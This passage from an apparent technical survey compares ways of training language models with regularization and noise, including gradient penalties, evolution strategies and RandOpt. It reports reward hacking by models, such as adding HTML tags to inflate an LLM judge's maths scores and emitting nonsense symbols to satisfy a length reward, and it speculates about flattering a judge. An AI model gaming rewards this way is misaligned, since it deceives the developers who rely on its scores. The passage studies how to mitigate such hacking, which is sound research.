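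$$\frac{\hat L}{\Delta}+\frac{\beta\Delta}{2}+\beta\,\mathbb E\|Z\|.$$

A flatter maximum can reduce the first term, but the last term depends only on the policy's randomness and the proxy's smoothness. A very random policy can therefore have a flat average reward even if the proxy has sharp features.

The third part measures accuracy with the Bradley–Terry model, which converts the difference between two rewards into the probability that a person prefers the first answer. It uses the logistic function $s(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Take pairs of similar answers whose true rewards differ by at most $\kappa$ but whose proxy rewards differ by more than $K$, with $K>\kappa$. If such pairs occur with probability $P$, the proxy's average log loss exceeds that of the true reward by at least

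$$2\,\big(s(K)-s(\kappa)\big)^2P.$$

With $K=3$ and $\kappa=0.5$, the proxy assigns a probability of more than 95% to people preferring one answer, when the true probability is at most 62%. If this happens for one pair in ten, the excess loss is at least 0.022.

The argument has gaps even for continuous actions. The inequality shows that sharp differences make a proxy inaccurate, but a proxy without them can still be wrong. The second part keeps the upper limit from Lee and Yoon's proof, but a guarantee needs a lower limit. The new proof assumes that, for any small shift in the action, some weight change produces it. Under that assumption, one could derive a lower limit from the direction in which the action responds least to the weights, but the stated result uses the direction in which it responds most.

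The argument is harder to apply to text because it assumes Gaussian actions and a distance between them. If distance means the number of edits, the true reward does not change gradually, since "The answer is 12" and "the answer is 13" differ by one character but one may be correct and the other wrong. Ackermann and colleagues suggest measuring distance in a space that captures meaning, such as the model's hidden states. They concede that a maths reward may still not change gradually, since only one answer in one format might be rewarded.

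They also warn that the method could favour flat but incorrect maxima. For example, suppose a judge gives full marks to any long, confident answer. Adding or removing a sentence barely changes the reward, so the maximum is flat, and the penalty could make this kind of hacking more likely. A developer watching the length of the gradient would see nothing wrong. They did not observe this problem in their experiments, but recommend considering it whenever using the method in a new setting.

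### Results with imperfect rewards

Ackermann and colleagues tested the link between flatness and reward accuracy by training Pythia 1B to summarize Reddit posts. They measured the training reward's error against a stronger reward model, which they treated as the "true" reward. At intervals, they reset the KL penalty's reference model to a more recent version of the model being trained. Between resets, the gradient, the sharpness and the training reward's error fell together. This supports the predicted correlation but does not show that flatness caused the improvement in accuracy.

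The clearest results on reward hacking come from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. The judge, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, was given the correct solution and scored each answer from 1 to 5. Without regularization, a model learned to add brackets and HTML tags that inflated the judge's scores. The table gives test accuracy in percent, measured by a rule that compares each final answer with the correct one.

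| Training | 0.5B model, judge | 1.5B model, judge | 0.5B model, rule | 1.5B model, rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No regularization | 20.7 | 1.9 | 52.1 | 72.9 |
| KL penalty | 24.2 | 55.5 | 44.2 | 72.4 |
| Gradient regularization | 41.0 | 67.8 | 56.2 | 75.7 |

With the judge, the 1.5-billion-parameter model was almost useless without regularization, and the gradient penalty beat the KL penalty by 12.3 points. The results for this model don't include variation between runs. The smaller model's results are averages over three runs, and the gradient penalty's 16.8-point advantage over the KL penalty is much larger than the variation between them. Even with the gradient penalty, the judge was less useful than a reliable reward. Training the larger model with the rule gave 72.9% without regularization.

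Gradient regularization also helped when the reward came from the rule, so some of its benefit may come from better training in general. But for both models, its gain over the KL penalty was larger with the judge than with the rule, as one would expect if it also reduced reward hacking.

On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, gradient regularization beat the KL penalty for all three model sizes, with win rates of 18.5% against 16.9%, 29.2% against 27.6%, and 59.2% against 52.8%. GPT-4.1 nano supplied the preferences used to train the reward model and also judged the final outputs, so the test can detect errors in imitating GPT-4.1 nano but not weaknesses in that model's judgement.

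The direction of weight changes may also reveal hacking. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that the main directions of the updates changed much more in runs with hacking than in clean ones. Restricting the gradient to directions from a clean run delayed the hacking. This method requires a trustworthy run for comparison, but it does not assume that hacks are sharp.

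### Evolution strategies for language models

Evolution strategies (ES) need only the reward of each noisy model. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used them to fine-tune every weight of models with up to 8 billion parameters. At each step, they evaluated 30 noisy copies, standardized the rewards to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and updated the weights with

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\frac{\alpha}{30}\sum_{n=1}^{30}z_n\,\varepsilon_n,$$

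where $\varepsilon_n$ is the Gaussian noise for copy $n$, $z_n$ is its standardized reward and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The copies always chose the most probable token, so differences in reward came only from the weights. The method stores random seeds instead of the noise itself and needs no memory for computing gradients.

The main test was Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The table shows accuracy in percent. PPO, GRPO and ES processed the same number of training examples, and the GRPO column shows the better result from two group sizes.

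| Model | Before training | PPO | GRPO | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10.0 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.2 | 55.1 | 54.2 | 66.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.4 | 11.2 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

Qiu and colleagues found that ES was the most accurate method on all seven models they tried, even though they used the same ES settings throughout and tuned PPO and GRPO for each model. This is strong evidence that ES does better on Countdown, but we can infer little about other tasks from one arithmetic puzzle. ES also worked with only 30 copies, which is surprising because earlier work had used 10,000 or more for far smaller networks. Qiu and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may effectively depend on only a small number of directions in the weights.

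### Whether evolution strategies reduce reward hacking

Qiu and colleagues also claim that ES is less prone to reward hacking than reinforcement learning. ES maximizes the average reward of many noisy copies of a model, and they argue that when one model hacks the reward, models with slightly different weights rarely score as well. They add that reinforcement learning samples tokens at random, so it is more likely to find a single token that exploits the reward.

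To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer briefly. The reward depended only on how close the answer's length was to that of a short correct answer. GRPO sometimes produced nonsense symbols when its KL penalty was zero or weak. ES did not, although it had no KL penalty. ES diverged from the original model by 0.81 at a reward of about 0.92, while GRPO diverged by 1.59 at a reward of 0.91.

The explanation fits this task poorly. If the correct answer is "Red", then "Sky" and "###" earn the same full reward, so there are many possible hacks, and they need not be fragile. ES may have avoided them only because it never found them. Its copies always chose the most probable token, so a nonsense symbol could appear only if the noise made it the top choice. The divergence figures also exclude the runs with reward hacking, which makes it harder to tell how those runs differed from the successful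 ones.

ES selects for stable solutions only if its noise is large enough, and this helps only if the hack is more fragile than the intended behaviour. A habit such as flattering the judge could survive a lot of weight noise.

One could test the two explanations separately by starting ES from a model that already hacks the reward. If the model returned to honest answers, the hack would probably be fragile. If it kept hacking, ES's earlier success would probably have come from failing to discover the hack. Measuring the reward of hacked and honest models under the same weight noise would also help. Until someone runs these tests, the brevity experiment is a promising result from one model and one simple reward. Qiu and colleagues say that their smoothing hypothesis still lacks direct evidence.

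They also suggest that ES makes models more resistant to adversarial attacks and later fine-tuning. They extrapolate this from Lehman and colleagues' finding that ES agents tolerate weight noise, but they do not test it in their own experiments.

### Choosing among random perturbations

RandOpt goes further and makes no updates at all. In *Neural Thickets* (2026), Gan and Isola argue that a large pretrained model has many specialists nearby in weight space, which random noise can find. RandOpt works as follows:

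1. Create $N$ copies of the model with different random noise in their weights.
2. Score each copy on a small set of examples.
3. Keep the best $K$.
4. For a new question, let all $K$ copies answer and return the most common answer.

According to *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?* (2026), RandOpt matched gradient-based training for large enough models. RandOpt must generate $N$ answers for each selection example during its search, and then $K$ answers instead of one for every later question.

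Copies can get good selection scores by luck, without being specialists. Suppose 1,000 copies all have a true accuracy of 50%, and each is tested on 100 questions. If their errors are independent, the best copy will score about 66%. The real effect is probably smaller because copies of one model make many of the same mistakes, but measuring how good the selected copies are still requires fresh questions. A fair comparison would also take a vote over the same number of answers from the original model.

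In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) tested whether the weights need to change. They froze the model and added a random bias to its logits, the raw scores for each token. With the same selection and voting, this worked as well as or better than adding noise to all the weights on most reasoning tasks. Adding noise to a single block of layers also recovered much of the improvement. They calculated that a small weight change acts mainly by shifting the logits, so they attribute the gains to varied outputs, selection and voting.

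Adding noise only to the logits was the weakest option for ALP. This is compatible with the RandOpt finding because RandOpt needs models that answer differently, whereas ALP is meant to make the computation inside one model tolerate errors.

Dufour and colleagues also tested image models under domain shift, including on satellite images. Logit noise with selection and voting improved performance substantially, while noise in all the weights added little. This is evidence of robustness only for image models, and the improvement did not come from weight noise.

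CoRP, the method in *Consolidating Rewarded Perturbations for LLM Post-Training* (2026), uses the scores of RandOpt's perturbations to combine them into a single model, which avoids generating $K$ answers per question. The simplest way is to average the perturbations, weighted by their standardized rewards, but that amounts to one ES step. A consolidation method should therefore outperform both ES and voting with logit noise with equal compute.

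### Which results measure robustness

The table separates evidence about task scores from evidence about robustness.

| Method | Evidence about task scores | Evidence about robustness |
|---|---|---|
| PSN-GRPO and C3PO | Maths and other reasoning problems | None for damaged questions or changed weights |
| ALP | Maths, with and without Python | Stable training despite software mismatch |
| Gradient regularization | Maths with a reliable rule | True accuracy after training with a fallible judge |
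| ES | Countdown | No observed hacking in one brevity task |
| RandOpt | Reasoning tasks | None for damaged questions |
| Logit noise with selection and voting | Reasoning tasks | Domain shift in images |

None of these language-model experiments tests whether the trained model is more robust to typos, reworded instructions or later weight changes. Developers could test this with little compute by running models they have already trained with GRPO, ALP and gradient regularization on altered versions of the same maths problems.
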